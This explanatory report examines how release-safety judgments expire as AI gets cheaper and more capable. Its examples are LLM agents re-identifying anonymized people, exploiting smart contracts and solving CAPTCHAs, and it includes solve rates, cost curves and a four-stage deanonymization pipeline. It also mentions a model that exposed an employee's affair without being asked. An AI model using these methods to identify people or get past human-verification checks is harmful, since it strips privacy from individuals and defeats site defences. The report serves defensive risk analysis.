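# Safety judgments that expire as AI capabilities grow

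## How can something that was safe to release become unsafe without changing?

The emails of about 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, have been public since the early 2000s. More than twenty years later, in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues sorted the half-million messages by employee, gave them to a commercial language model and asked it to describe everyone each employee corresponded with. The model identified a married trader who was having an affair with a coworker, though no one had prompted it to look for affairs.

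Reading all the emails had become much easier, though the emails had not changed. The same thing happens in computer security, privacy and research policy. Someone releases an artifact, such as a dataset, a program, a trained AI model, a scientific paper or a security test, to people they do not control. They usually make a safety judgment first, which is a claim that the release will not enable unacceptable harm. That claim depends on some protection, such as the removal of names or a code that takes too long to break. As attackers acquire better tools, the judgment can become false without anyone revising it, even though the artifact and its protection have not changed.

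Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, tested how well different AI models could identify people from the same text. They generated 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people, removed the names, and had the models try to name the speakers using the same web search service. On the same 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from April 2025, named 42% of the speakers, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95% at its highest reasoning setting. Fifteen months of progress does not explain the whole gap, since GPT-4.1 Mini is a small, cheap model and the sample left out interviews whose speakers no model had named. On all 822 interviews, the best models named just under half.

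### Safe against whom, and when

"Safe to release" is shorthand for "safe against these attackers, with these tools, at this date", but releasers seldom spell out those conditions. Safety engineers come closer when they write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, because a safety case can include a period of validity. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how long a case stays valid and why. In the case under review, Google DeepMind assumed that if one model stayed below an alert threshold, models developed before the next scheduled test would not reach the "critical capability level", the dangerous level of ability that the threshold is meant to warn of. The reviewers objected that the company was meanwhile trying to build many of the capabilities that could undermine the argument.

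A safety judgment expires when it was true at the time of release but later becomes false because attackers have become more capable. If the attackers in question could already have carried out the attack on the day of release, with tools they could obtain then, the judgment was mistaken from the start, no matter how long the error took to discover.

Some safety judgments are wrong from the start rather than expiring later. In March 2025, for example, the US government published 2,343 scanned files on the assassination of President Kennedy. Carlini and colleagues ran a language model over the 83,741 pages and confirmed 708 Social Security numbers, while a conventional pipeline of text recognition and data-scanning software found 142. Capable models were already on sale when the files came out, and a patient person could have read many of the numbers off the page, so anyone who judged the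 files free of exploitable personal data was mistaken at the time. Testing before release catches errors like this, but it cannot catch an expiry, because the tool that will defeat the protection does not exist yet.

Even when a file is published permanently, it is useful to distinguish a claim that it is safe from present attackers from a claim that it is safe from all future ones, and to know which claim failed. The releaser can check the first, but the second is a forecast, which can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. A file that stays on the internet forever does have to be safe forever, so a judgment about present attackers is arguably too narrow, and its later failure can be seen as a mistake of scope.

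The evidence does not always show whether something was safe when it was released. The first published attack shows only that a protection had failed by then, since earlier attackers may have kept quiet. Some cases are also borderline, such as the interview transcripts that Anthropic released in December 2025, which an outside researcher had partly re-identified by January.

### Difficulty, absence and control

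Protection by difficulty lasts only while attackers lack the skill, money or patience to extract harmful information that is in the release or can be inferred from it. Often nobody designed this barrier. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) gave the name "latent structural constraints" to difficulties and expenses that arise from the state of technology and happen to limit unwanted conduct. A fence is an explicit constraint, while the inability of passers-by to see into a closed bag is a latent one. Surden argued that society has relied on the effort and expense of searching and collating records to keep people anonymous, and that because no statute lists this protection, policymakers tend to notice it only after a new technology has eroded it.

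Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, documented one such loss. They removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News and had an AI agent with web search try to identify the users. It named 226 of them correctly for $1 to $4 a profile, doing in minutes what could take a human investigator hours. These users had all linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to hide. The agent needed no superhuman ability, because it relied on clues that a skilled investigator would also have recognised. The users lost their protection because identifying people from such clues had become cheap.

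Protection by absence holds because the harmful information is not in the release, and no tool can extract what is not there. The best-developed example is differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics with random noise added. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards institute NIST, describe the promise: the published result will be about the same whether or not any given person contributed data. Formally, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs,

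Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The inequality doesn't include the attacker's skill or computing power, so the guarantee holds even if either grows. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2025) contrasts this provable limit with ad hoc methods of sanitising data, which attackers have repeatedly broken. The strength of the guarantee depends on ε, though. With ε = 1, one person's data can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7. With ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000, which guarantees very little.

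Someone who releases a text can also wrongly believe that it no longer contains sensitive information. Wen and Li's interviews contained no names, but a role, a project and a span of years were often enough to identify one person. Deleting the names had left that information in the text, and the speakers were protected only because it was difficult to work out who they were.

Protection by control works because the releaser can limit or withdraw access. Wen and Li, for example, have withheld their transcripts and are designing a hosted service where researchers can use them under supervision. Better attack tools weaken this protection by helping someone steal the files or get past a filter, because access controls themselves rely on being difficult to break. But the releaser can change those controls. Protection by absence often depends on control too. Near and Darais warn that a breach of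 the raw data completely nullifies any differential privacy guarantee for that dataset.

Capability growth therefore bears most directly on protection by difficulty, and for that kind one can estimate how long it will last.

### When an attack becomes worth its cost

Let C(t) be the cost of an attack t years after release, and V its value to the attacker. An attacker who is in it for the money leaves the target alone while C(t) exceeds V. Suppose that the cost starts at C0 and halves every h years, so that C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h). Setting C(t) equal to V and solving for t gives the moment of crossing:

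t* = h × log2(C0/V).

An attack that costs $400 and yields $2 becomes worthwhile only after its cost falls 200-fold, or about 7.6 halvings. That would take about 7.6 years if the cost halves yearly, or about 1.9 years if it halves every three months.

The estimate depends most on how fast the cost of AI work falls, and measurements of that rate differ a good deal. An error in h changes the whole answer in proportion, while a releaser who makes the attack ten times as expensive gains only 3.3 halvings, which is 3.3 years in the slow case and ten months in the fast one.

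Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked what it cost to run standard tests of science knowledge, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. For the most cost-efficient models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance, but cautioned that the fastest declines might not last. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the difference to Epoch AI's use of the price per token, a fragment of text that models process, because newer models use many more tokens per question. An attacker pays for the finished answer, so the estimate of 5 to 10 is the better guide here.

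Other estimates show a slower decline. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculated that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. The models in each tier presumably improve over time, so these figures probably understate how fast prices fall at fixed capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates the part of the decline that comes from better algorithms rather than cheaper chips as a factor of 3.22 a year on one science test, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

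| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Halving time | $400 attack falls to $2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du, mid-tier models | 1.6× | 1.55 years | 11.8 years |
| Du, economy models | 1.9× | 1.10 years | 8.4 years |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, algorithms only | 3.2× | 7 months | 4.5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 5× | 5.2 months | 3.3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 10× | 3.6 months | 2.3 years |
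| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level on PhD-level science questions | 40× | 2.3 months | 1.4 years |

The cost of a real attack falls less smoothly than in the formula. Until a model can do the job, the cost is that of a human expert, and then it drops at once to the cost of running the model. If an investigator's time on a profile costs $400, the agent that Lermen and colleagues built accounted for nearly the whole 200-fold fall in a single step. Other costs, which may include checking the results, buying data or risking arrest, hardly fall. If they come to more than $2 a target, the attack in the example never becomes profitable, however cheap the model gets.

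Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with the AI company Anthropic, measured an attack very close to the point where it becomes profitable. They tested AI agents on smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain that automatically hold and move money. In October 2025 they ran the agents, in simulation only, against 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. One pass with the model GPT-5 cost $3,476 and found two flaws worth a total of $3,694, an average profit of $109 per flaw. Two flaws are too few for a reliable average, but the trend is clearer. Across successive models, the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit had been falling by about 22% every two months, which halves it in about five and a half months.

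### What else moves

The value V also changes. Carlini and colleagues model an attack's worth as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and building the exploit. Cheap AI lowers that cost, but it can also raise the profit per victim, because a program that reads a victim's messages can fit its demand to what that victim most wants hidden. Stolen secrets can also lose value with age. An Enron password from 2002 probably opens nothing today, though a Social Security number usually stays with its holder for life. One of the flaws Xiao and colleagues found was worth about $2,500 at the time and would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract held more money.

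The formula can also account for a secret that steadily loses value. If the value starts at V0 and halves every g years, the attack becomes worthwhile after log2(C0/V0) ÷ (1/h − 1/g) years, but only if the cost falls faster than the value. If the cost halves every year and the value every two years, the $400 attack on a $2 secret becomes worthwhile after about 15 years instead of 7.6. If both halve every year, it never does. Carlini and colleagues expect that attacks too expensive today will eventually become profitable as models get cheaper. That expectation is sound for secrets that keep their value but weaker for those that lose it.

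A protection can fail even if attackers' software never improves, because auxiliary data, the outside information that attackers match against the release, tends to accumulate as people post more and old records go online. Wen and Li cite the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who argued in 2009 that a dataset that looks anonymous at release can become identifiable in this way. In their own experiment, GPT-4.1 Mini named 11% of the 143 speakers from the text alone and 42% when it could search the web for outside information.

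Defences improve as well. The agents that find flaws in contracts can also help patch them, as Xiao and colleagues point out, and a developer who runs one before release may remove the flaw. But this helps only if someone still maintains the artifact. When Carlini and colleagues reported flaws that a model had found in little-used browser extensions, only one developer replied, and that developer fixed the problem.

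### Irrevocable release

An expired safety judgment matters more when the releaser can't take the artifact back. If the artifact can be withdrawn, the harm occurs between the judgment's expiry and the time someone notices and acts. If nobody can recall the copies, the release has to withstand every later attacker for as long as its information matters, because new tools also work on copies made years earlier. Waiting has what economists call option value, because a releaser who waits can still publish next year but can't undo an irrevocable release. Lermen and colleagues accordingly suggest that, before a dataset becomes irreversibly public, researchers study whether AI agents could use it to identify people.

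Even when a released artifact can't be recalled or repaired, people can sometimes protect what it puts at risk. CyberInsider notes that smart contracts can't be changed once deployed, so nobody could repair the two that Xiao and colleagues found to be flawed. In one case, a well-meaning hacker took the money before an attacker could and returned it to its owners, leaving nothing in the contract to steal. In the other, an attacker found the same flaw four days after the AI agent did and took about $1,000. People can likewise change a leaked password or cancel a card. The Enron trader has no comparable remedy, because the emails are on too many computers to withdraw and the affair can't be changed the way a password can.

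## What do CAPTCHAs show about protections that rest on machines being weak?

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website may ask visitors to solve before they can open an account or post a comment, such as typing some warped letters or clicking every photograph that contains a bus. The name is short for "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart". A program sets the puzzle and marks the answer, and the site relies on most people passing and most programs failing. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, cite a count of more than 10 million commercial websites that use CAPTCHAs.

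Unlike most protections, a CAPTCHA relies almost entirely on the difficulty of a task. An attacker sees the same puzzle as everyone else, and the puzzle keeps programs out only while they are bad at solving it. Its inventors knew this and planned for it.

### The bargain of 2003

In the 2003 paper *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*, Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford proposed building tests on problems that AI researchers had not managed to solve, much as cryptographers build codes on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. Such a test would tell people from machines as long as its problem stayed unsolved. They also planned for the test to expire if someone wrote a program that passed it, and they counted this as a gain because it would give AI research a solution to an open problem.

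An attacker can also hire people to solve the puzzles, a third outcome that those two leave out. Wang and colleagues put the market price of human solving at 0.5 to 2 US cents a puzzle, with 80–90% of answers right at the first try. Hiring people defeats the test without advancing AI. When a program does pass, AI research benefits, but every website that still uses the test bears the loss, and the arrangement includes no way to notify those websites that the test has failed.

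### Text, photographs and logic

Each generation of CAPTCHA has relied on a different assumption about what machines could not do. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trace the sequence from warped text to photographs, logic puzzles and interactive tasks.

Warped-text CAPTCHAs relied on programs being unable to read distorted letters. The computer-vision researchers Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik published an attack on one such test in 2003, the year of von Ahn's paper. Designers responded by distorting the letters more, but by the mid-2010s neural networks read them more accurately than people did. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general-purpose models on text puzzles, and four of the models transcribed every puzzle correctly.

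Websites then turned to grids of photographs, assuming that machines could not recognise objects in varied real scenes. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 is the best-known example. Earlier attacks solved about 70% of its image challenges, and in 2024 Andreas Plesner, Tobias Vontobel and Roger Wattenhofer reported solving 100%.

Logic-puzzle CAPTCHAs rested on the assumption that a machine might recognise objects and still fail to reason about them. The visitor has to rotate an object, match icons or, in a puzzle called "Bingo", swap two cells of a grid to complete a line. Results from Open CaptchaWorld, a 2025 collection of 20 puzzle types, seemed to support the assumption: people solved 93.3% of the puzzles and the best AI agent solved 40.0%. In May 2026, the paper *CaptchaMind* still cited the figure of around 40% as a sign of how hard the puzzles were, but it was already out of date for some of them.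 In February 2026, Liu and colleagues had found that leading models passed Bingo 80–90% of the time, and that two of them always passed "Select Animal", which asks for a named animal in a grid of pictures.

The two results are compatible because 40% is an average over all the types, while the later figures are for particular types. The average has risen slowly. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), published in September by a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, compares seven models on 16 of the types, and the best model solved 56.3%. But a website uses particular puzzles, so its owner needs the figure for those and can learn little from an average.

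Wang and colleagues ran seven models from 2025 on 18 of the CAPTCHA types in Open CaptchaWorld. They counted eleven types as broken, meaning that the models averaged more than 40% on them. The models stayed below 20% on six types, even with carefully written instructions. Wang and colleagues thought five of these six were better candidates for long-term use, because the difficulty seemed to come from the models' weakness at judging position and number.

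*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has since built new puzzles of the same types and tested newer systems on them. The table compares the two sets of results for the six types that Wang and colleagues found hard.

| Task | GPT-5, in Wang and colleagues | Best system, in Zhang and colleagues | People, in Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click icons in a given order | 10% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
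| Mark the end of a path | 15% | 88.5% | 100% |
| Match an object's rotation | 0% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Point to the largest area | 20% | 60.6% | 97.5% |
| Add up the dice in a picture | 0% | 22.5% | 83.0% |
| Select the grid squares that show an object | 30% | 12.5% | 73.5% |

Four of the six types passed the 40% mark within about a year of GPT-5's release. The comparison is loose because the puzzles differ, and the fall in the last row suggests that some of the new ones are harder. For three of those four types, the best system is a small model that Zhang and colleagues trained on these same types. General-purpose models by themselves passed 40% on three types. Still, most of the puzzle types that looked durable in 2025 were no longer durable by September 2026, and the explanation based on models' deeper limits had not predicted which ones would last.

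### Puzzles designed against agents

AI agents can now operate a browser by looking at the screen, clicking and dragging. Liu and colleagues argue that these agents will solve any CAPTCHA that breaks down into small steps they can check. They therefore designed 27 new types of CAPTCHA that require the solver to follow motion, keep track of something across several steps or drag a piece precisely into place. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles. The best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9%, and five others solved between 0.9% and 3.2%.

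The low scores partly reflect how Liu and colleagues chose the puzzles. They kept a type only if one current model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed fewer than 30% of a trial set and people passed more than 90%. This is a sensible way to design a test against current attackers, but it selects for the weaknesses of current models. The headline figure is also probably based on few attempts. GPT-5.2's score on every type is a multiple of 20%, which suggests it tried five puzzles of each type and passed eight out of 135.

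By September, Ant Group's UI-Venus-2, whose training included artificial CAPTCHAs, had done far better, solving 54.5% of the puzzles its developers tried. They used only 15 of the 27 types, so this result is not directly comparable with the earlier 5.9%. The best general-purpose model solved 20.4% on the same 15 types. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) add in *TuringSpace* that several of the 27 types depend on animation or timed clicks, which screenshots cannot convey. An agent may fail such a puzzle because it did not see the information it needed.

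Liu and colleagues also defend their design on grounds of cost. GPT-5.2's run cost $3,122, or about $390 per pass if it did pass eight puzzles, against a cent or so for a human solver. At the rates of price decline that Gundlach and colleagues measured, that gap would close in roughly five to seven years. Yet seven months after Liu and colleagues published, a specialised model was solving half of the puzzles it tried. It had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was presumably cheap to run.

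Ding and colleagues tried a different design in November 2026. Their 125 tasks test spatial understanding, such as moving a sofa round the corner of a corridor. The tasks have no time limit and show every clue on the screen. People solved 94.1% and GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%. At its maximum reasoning setting, Astra reached 83.2% on one of the three sets of puzzles. Ding and colleagues built the tasks to measure and train AI models, and the gap reflects a real difference in spatial skill. But a website that used these puzzles to keep out programs would be mistaken from the start, because a model already on sale when they were published could solve most of them.

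The same work suggests one reason new designs may not last long. A site needs a generator that produces endless new puzzles, so that nobody can memorise the answers, but the generator can produce training examples just as easily. Training on puzzles from Ding and colleagues' generator raised a small open model's solve rate from 1.6% to 33.1%.

### Why a partial success is enough

In June 2026 Song and colleagues concluded that agents "remain brittle" at CAPTCHAs. They tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle, first on plain pages and then under harder conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on plain pages, solving 90.0% of the puzzles. It solved 79.2% when distracting material surrounded the puzzle and 62.0% when five of the kinds were made harder. When the test also required a plausible sequence of actions on the way to the answer, it solved 23.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in that condition,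 solving 45.0%.

These scores are poor for an assistant that has to get through a checkout page on its owner's behalf. For an attacker they may be ample, because an attacker can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Wang and colleagues use this formula to estimate risk from single-try scores. An attacker who succeeds on 40% of tries has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, and at 60% the chance is 94%. Gemini's 45% becomes 83%. Even the 5.9% that Liu and colleagues report becomes 17%, and an attacker with unlimited tries would need about 17 on average to succeed. Liu and colleagues therefore call a machine pass rate of 50% a critical failure and say a robust defence must push the rate close to zero. They add that limiting the number of attempts can reduce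 the remaining risk.

Repeated tries are not fully independent. Zhang and colleagues let their trained model attempt each puzzle five times, and its success rate rose from 70.5% for one try to 86.0% for five, whereas the formula predicts 99.8%. Much of the gap arises because the average mixes easy puzzle types with nearly impossible ones. Within a single type, the formula can come close. On a sliding puzzle, the model succeeded 42.2% of the time with one try and 91.0% with five, against a predicted 93.5%. On the task of marking the end of a path, five tries raised its success rate from 16.1% to only 43.2%, against a predicted 58%. The formula can therefore be a fair guide for a site that serves one kind of puzzle, but it overstates the risk to a site whose puzzles include some that a given model almost never solves.

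Wang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could do better by remembering earlier failures. Across nine hard CAPTCHA types, GPT-5 with a memory of the session succeeded within three tries 24.4% of the time, compared with the 21.0% predicted if the tries were independent. They ran only five rounds of each type, so the difference means little.

### What defenders reply

Defenders can object that these experiments test the visible puzzle, which is only part of a modern system. A website may also score a visitor's pointer movements, device and network, and it can turn away someone who gave the right answer. Song and colleagues' stricter condition imitates part of this, and on the eight kinds of puzzle where they applied it, Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 88.0% to 23.8%. They say their checks do not reproduce a full commercial system, and the recorded solutions in Zhang and colleagues'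 dataset contain no realistic mouse movement. A high pass rate in the laboratory therefore shows that a model can solve the puzzle, but it probably overstates how often the model would get into a live site.

It is hard to know how much this overstates, because the companies that sell these systems keep their scoring rules secret and outsiders cannot repeat their measurements. Any figure a company publishes for the share of bots it stops is a seller's claim about its own product.

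Scoring users' behaviour also relies on a weakness of machines, because it assumes that programs do not move and click like people. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which programs learned to imitate human interaction well enough to pass such tests, so this protection can expire too. Checks on devices and networks are less vulnerable to AI progress, because a better model does not by itself give an attacker more phones or internet addresses.

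The defenders' other reply is that a CAPTCHA only has to make abuse cost more than it earns. Attackers could always hire people to solve the puzzles, which put a ceiling on that cost. GPT-5 cost less than 10 cents per solved puzzle on the types that Wang and colleagues counted as broken, and ten to a hundred times as much on the hard types. Human solvers, at 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle, may still have been cheaper even for many of the broken puzzles. A CAPTCHA therefore gave little protection to a website guarding something worth a dollar to an attacker, even before language models arrived. It still gave some protection afterwards if what the website guarded was worth a tenth of a cent. The harm from a CAPTCHA's expiry comes when machines become cheaper than human solvers, which can be well after a model first passes the test.

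### Replacing the test

A website can replace a CAPTCHA overnight, without anyone else's consent and without recalling copies. GPT-5 had solved Select Animal more than 95% of the time, but its success rate fell to 0% when Wang and colleagues made a small change that required the solver to click every visible eye of the animal. The change worked much less well against Claude Sonnet 4.5, which still succeeded 23.3% of the time. By the retry formula, that gives it a 55% chance of success within three tries.

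Replacement also works because a CAPTCHA protects only the moment at which someone uses it. Attackers gain nothing by solving a puzzle from 2010 today, but if a new program can identify the people in an old dataset, attackers can still learn what it records about them. An expired CAPTCHA lets attackers through only until it is replaced, though fake accounts they opened before then may remain.

Designers cannot repeat this indefinitely. A cryptographer can respond to faster computers with longer keys, which barely inconvenience honest users, but a CAPTCHA has to stay easy for people, whose abilities do not improve from year to year. Some puzzles have already reached that limit. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, two human volunteers solved only 65.5% of one kind of picture puzzle, and the trained model matched or beat them on four of the 20 types. Making such a puzzle harder would shut out people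 along with programs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people with disabilities may bear more of the burden.

The repair also depends on someone noticing the failure. Wang and colleagues advise operators to watch for a sudden rise in the pass rate or suspiciously similar solving times, and to change the puzzles regularly. Evidence from live sites suggests that many operators do not. In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,095 websites and sorted the CAPTCHAs they found into 18 kinds. According to Zhang and colleagues, six of the 18 ask the visitor to read text. Some sites therefore still rely on a task that machines mastered about a decade ago, though a count of kinds does not show what share of sites do.

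## Why do anonymized datasets become identifiable?

Before releasing a dataset about people, publishers usually delete names, and perhaps addresses and account numbers. The records stay anonymous only as long as nobody can work out whose they are, and a publisher can't replace the copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Re-identification means linking a nameless record to the person it describes. An attacker usually does this through linkage, which means finding a second source that contains names and matching details that appear in both. How well anonymization protects people therefore depends on how much other data the attacker can match against and how much work the matching takes, both of which can change after the dataset is released.

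### Three facts are often enough

In the 1990s many US states collected hospital records and passed them on to researchers and companies. The records often included a patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex, but no name. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney paid $20 for the voter registration list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which included the same three facts along with each voter's name and address. Sweeney explained in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) that anyone with both files could match them on the three shared fields and attach a name to a diagnosis. Her earliest example was the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, according to *How unique am I?*, a page from AboutMyInfo, a project she leads.

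Matching an anonymized record to a voter list gives a single name only if nobody else on the list has the same ZIP code, sex and birth date. The Cambridge list covered five ZIP codes, two sexes and about 36,500 possible birth dates, which makes about 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters. If voters were spread randomly over these combinations, about 86% of them would be the only person with theirs. Real voters cluster by age and neighbourhood, so the true share would be lower.

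Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of people in the United States were probably unique on ZIP code, birth date and sex. The figure was 53% with town instead of ZIP code, and 18% with county. The 87% estimate is probably too high. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, recalculated it as 61% and found 63% in the 2000 census, which still means that ZIP code, birth date and sex single out most Americans.

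Sweeney called such a combination a quasi-identifier. A publisher who knows about one can make it less identifying, for instance by giving only the year of birth and the first three digits of the ZIP code. A stricter rule, k-anonymity, requires every combination of values in these fields to occur in at least k records, so a match leads to a group instead of one person. But the publisher has to guess correctly which fields an attacker could look up.

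The hospital records were probably identifiable from the day the states released them, because voter lists were on sale and ordinary database software could match them to the records. In this report's terms, the safety judgment was mistaken from the start and did not expire.

### When any detail can be a clue

Netflix, then a film rental company, published the ratings of 500,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the names but kept the date of each rating. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that an attacker who knew between two and eight of a subscriber's ratings could usually find that subscriber's record. The attacker's dates could be two weeks off, and some of the ratings could be wrong.

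Narayanan and Shmatikov's algorithm scores every record by how well it fits what the attacker knows, then uses the scores to decide whether there is a match. It works on the Netflix data because people's tastes differ so much. Each subscriber had rated a tiny fraction of the films, and most had rated some obscure ones. For the vast majority of records, no other record was similar. Narayanan and Shmatikov used public reviews on the Internet Movie Database to find the Netflix records of known users, which also exposed those users' apparent political preferences.

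K-anonymity fails on data such as film ratings because it requires a fixed division between fields an attacker can look up and fields that are secret, and any rating can be either. A colleague who hears someone praise three films over lunch has auxiliary data about that person alone, and the publisher can't know which films they were.

Netflix's release also looks more like a mistake than a safety judgment that expired. The algorithm was new, but the reviews were already public, and the attack needed no technology that was unavailable at the time.

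### Ohm's argument about accumulation

In *Broken Promises of Privacy*, the legal scholar Paul Ohm (2009) described the usual practice as "release-and-forget", in which the publisher alters the records, hands them over and does not track what happens to them. Ohm objected that the records outlast the conditions the publisher prepared them for.

Besides the steady growth of auxiliary data, Ohm stressed that each successful re-identification makes the next one easier, a process he called accretion. Suppose an attacker puts a name to a record of film ratings. The attacker can use those ratings to find the same person in a dataset of book purchases, and the purchases may then help identify that person in a dataset of medical forum posts. A leak that seems harmless by itself can thus lead to a harmful one, and publishers who each judge only their own dataset will miss this.

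Ohm also argued that the problem has no clean technical solution, since "Data can be either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both." The details that make a record useful to a researcher also distinguish it from other records. In Ohm's example of a hospital table, deleting name, birth date, sex and ZIP code protects patients well but leaves only race and complaint, from which a researcher can learn very little.

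That claim depends heavily on the word "perfectly." A publisher may reasonably accept a small risk, and Ohm agreed that some techniques are very difficult to reverse. His evidence is also stronger for the claim that anonymization fails than for the claim that it weakens over time. Sweeney and the Netflix researchers attacked data that were probably identifiable from the start. Accretion convincingly explains how a sound judgment could expire, but measuring how fast this happens would require attacking the same records in the same way at several dates.

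### Why free text held out longer

Sweeney's method and Narayanan and Shmatikov's method both need data in columns. A program can compare two birth dates, but until recently it could do little with a message in which someone mentions moving north for a job just after a second child was born. An investigator had to read the message, infer roughly when and where the person moved, think of sources to search, and judge whether a candidate matched the details.

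People could always re-identify anonymized records by hand. In 2006 the internet company AOL published a sample of its users' search queries with numbers in place of screen names, and within days reporters at the *New York Times* had identified one of the users, a 62-year-old woman. But she was one person out of a very large number, and each further identification would have taken about as much work as the last, so investigators kept such effort for valuable targets. Identifying almost anyone else would have taken more work than it was worth to an attacker.

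Language models took over the reading, inferring and searching involved in identifying people. Lermen and colleagues ran an agent on Hacker News users for a few dollars a profile. It worked directly from a summary of each person's posts, without needing data arranged in columns or a new attack for each website.

### Four stages of an automated attack

An agent that searches the web freely is hard to study, because nobody can tell how much of its success comes from the model and how much from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that matches people between two fixed collections. In their main test it started from 987 LinkedIn profiles, which give real names and careers, and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The system has four stages:

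- **Extract.** A language model reads everything an account has posted and condenses it into a short description of the person, such as their work, interests and places they have mentioned.
- **Search.** Another model turns each description into a long list of numbers, arranged so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A computer can then pick the 100 closest candidates out of 89,000 very quickly.
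- **Reason.** A language model compares those candidates with the target and chooses the best one or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
- **Calibrate.** The system attaches a confidence score to each match and gives an answer only when the score is high enough.

The last stage matters because a wrong name is worse than no name for many attackers, and it harms an innocent person. Precision is the share of the attacker's names that are correct. Recall is the share of all the people who could be matched that the attacker names correctly. An attacker who names people only when sure will have high precision and low recall.

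For example, the agent named 226 of the 338 Hacker News users correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to name the rest. Its recall was 67% (226 of all 338 users) and its precision was 90% (226 of the 251 it named).

Lermen and colleagues compared the four-stage system with an older method, modelled on the Netflix attack, that matches people on a fixed list of 332 attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages.

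| Method, on the same 987 profiles | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The rise from 0.1% to 45.1% comes from comparing methods at one time on the same data, so it does not measure progress over the years. It may also overstate the new system's advantage, because the old method was designed for film ratings, not careers. The gap was smaller on film discussions from Reddit, where both methods received the same lists of titles, ratings and dates. At 99% precision, the old method found almost nobody and the new one found 2.8%.

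The film data support Ohm's point about accumulation. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both collections, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who keeps posting under the same pseudonym is therefore likely to become easier to identify, even if attackers' tools don't improve.

### How far the percentages carry

Both tests used people who had openly linked their accounts, so the 67% and 45.1% figures are probably too high for a typical anonymous account, as Lermen and colleagues warn.

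They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay the same in harder cases, since a well-calibrated attacker makes no guess when unsure. Even if that is right, precision would fall. At 99% precision and 45.1% recall, the system names the wrong person for roughly 0.5% of the profiles. If it correctly identified only 5% of a more careful population and got the same share wrong, its precision would be about 92%.

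In the main test, too, every target had an account somewhere in the collection. A real attacker often looks for people who are not there at all, and every name given for such a person is wrong. If π is the share of targets who do have a match, Lermen and colleagues show that

precision = π × T ÷ (π × T + π × W + (1 − π) × F),

where T is the share of matchable people named correctly, W the share of matchable people named wrongly, and F the share of unmatchable people for whom the attacker gives any name. Take an attacker with T = 50%, W = 1% and F = 0.1%. If everyone has a match, precision is 98%. If one target in a hundred does, it falls to 82%, and if one in a thousand does, to 33%.

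The attacker can respond by accepting only matches made with higher confidence. In an experiment on Reddit accounts by Lermen and colleagues, a simpler version of their system found about 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision, even when only one target in 10,000 had a match. On the LinkedIn test, increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 89,000 lowered recall at 90% precision only from 68% to 55%. They project about 45% for a million candidates, but that estimate extends a straight line well past the data.

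The system relies mainly on what people say, but their writing style can also identify them. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, had a language model pick out texts by the same author from tens of thousands of candidates. Its accuracy on anonymous peer reviews was well above chance.

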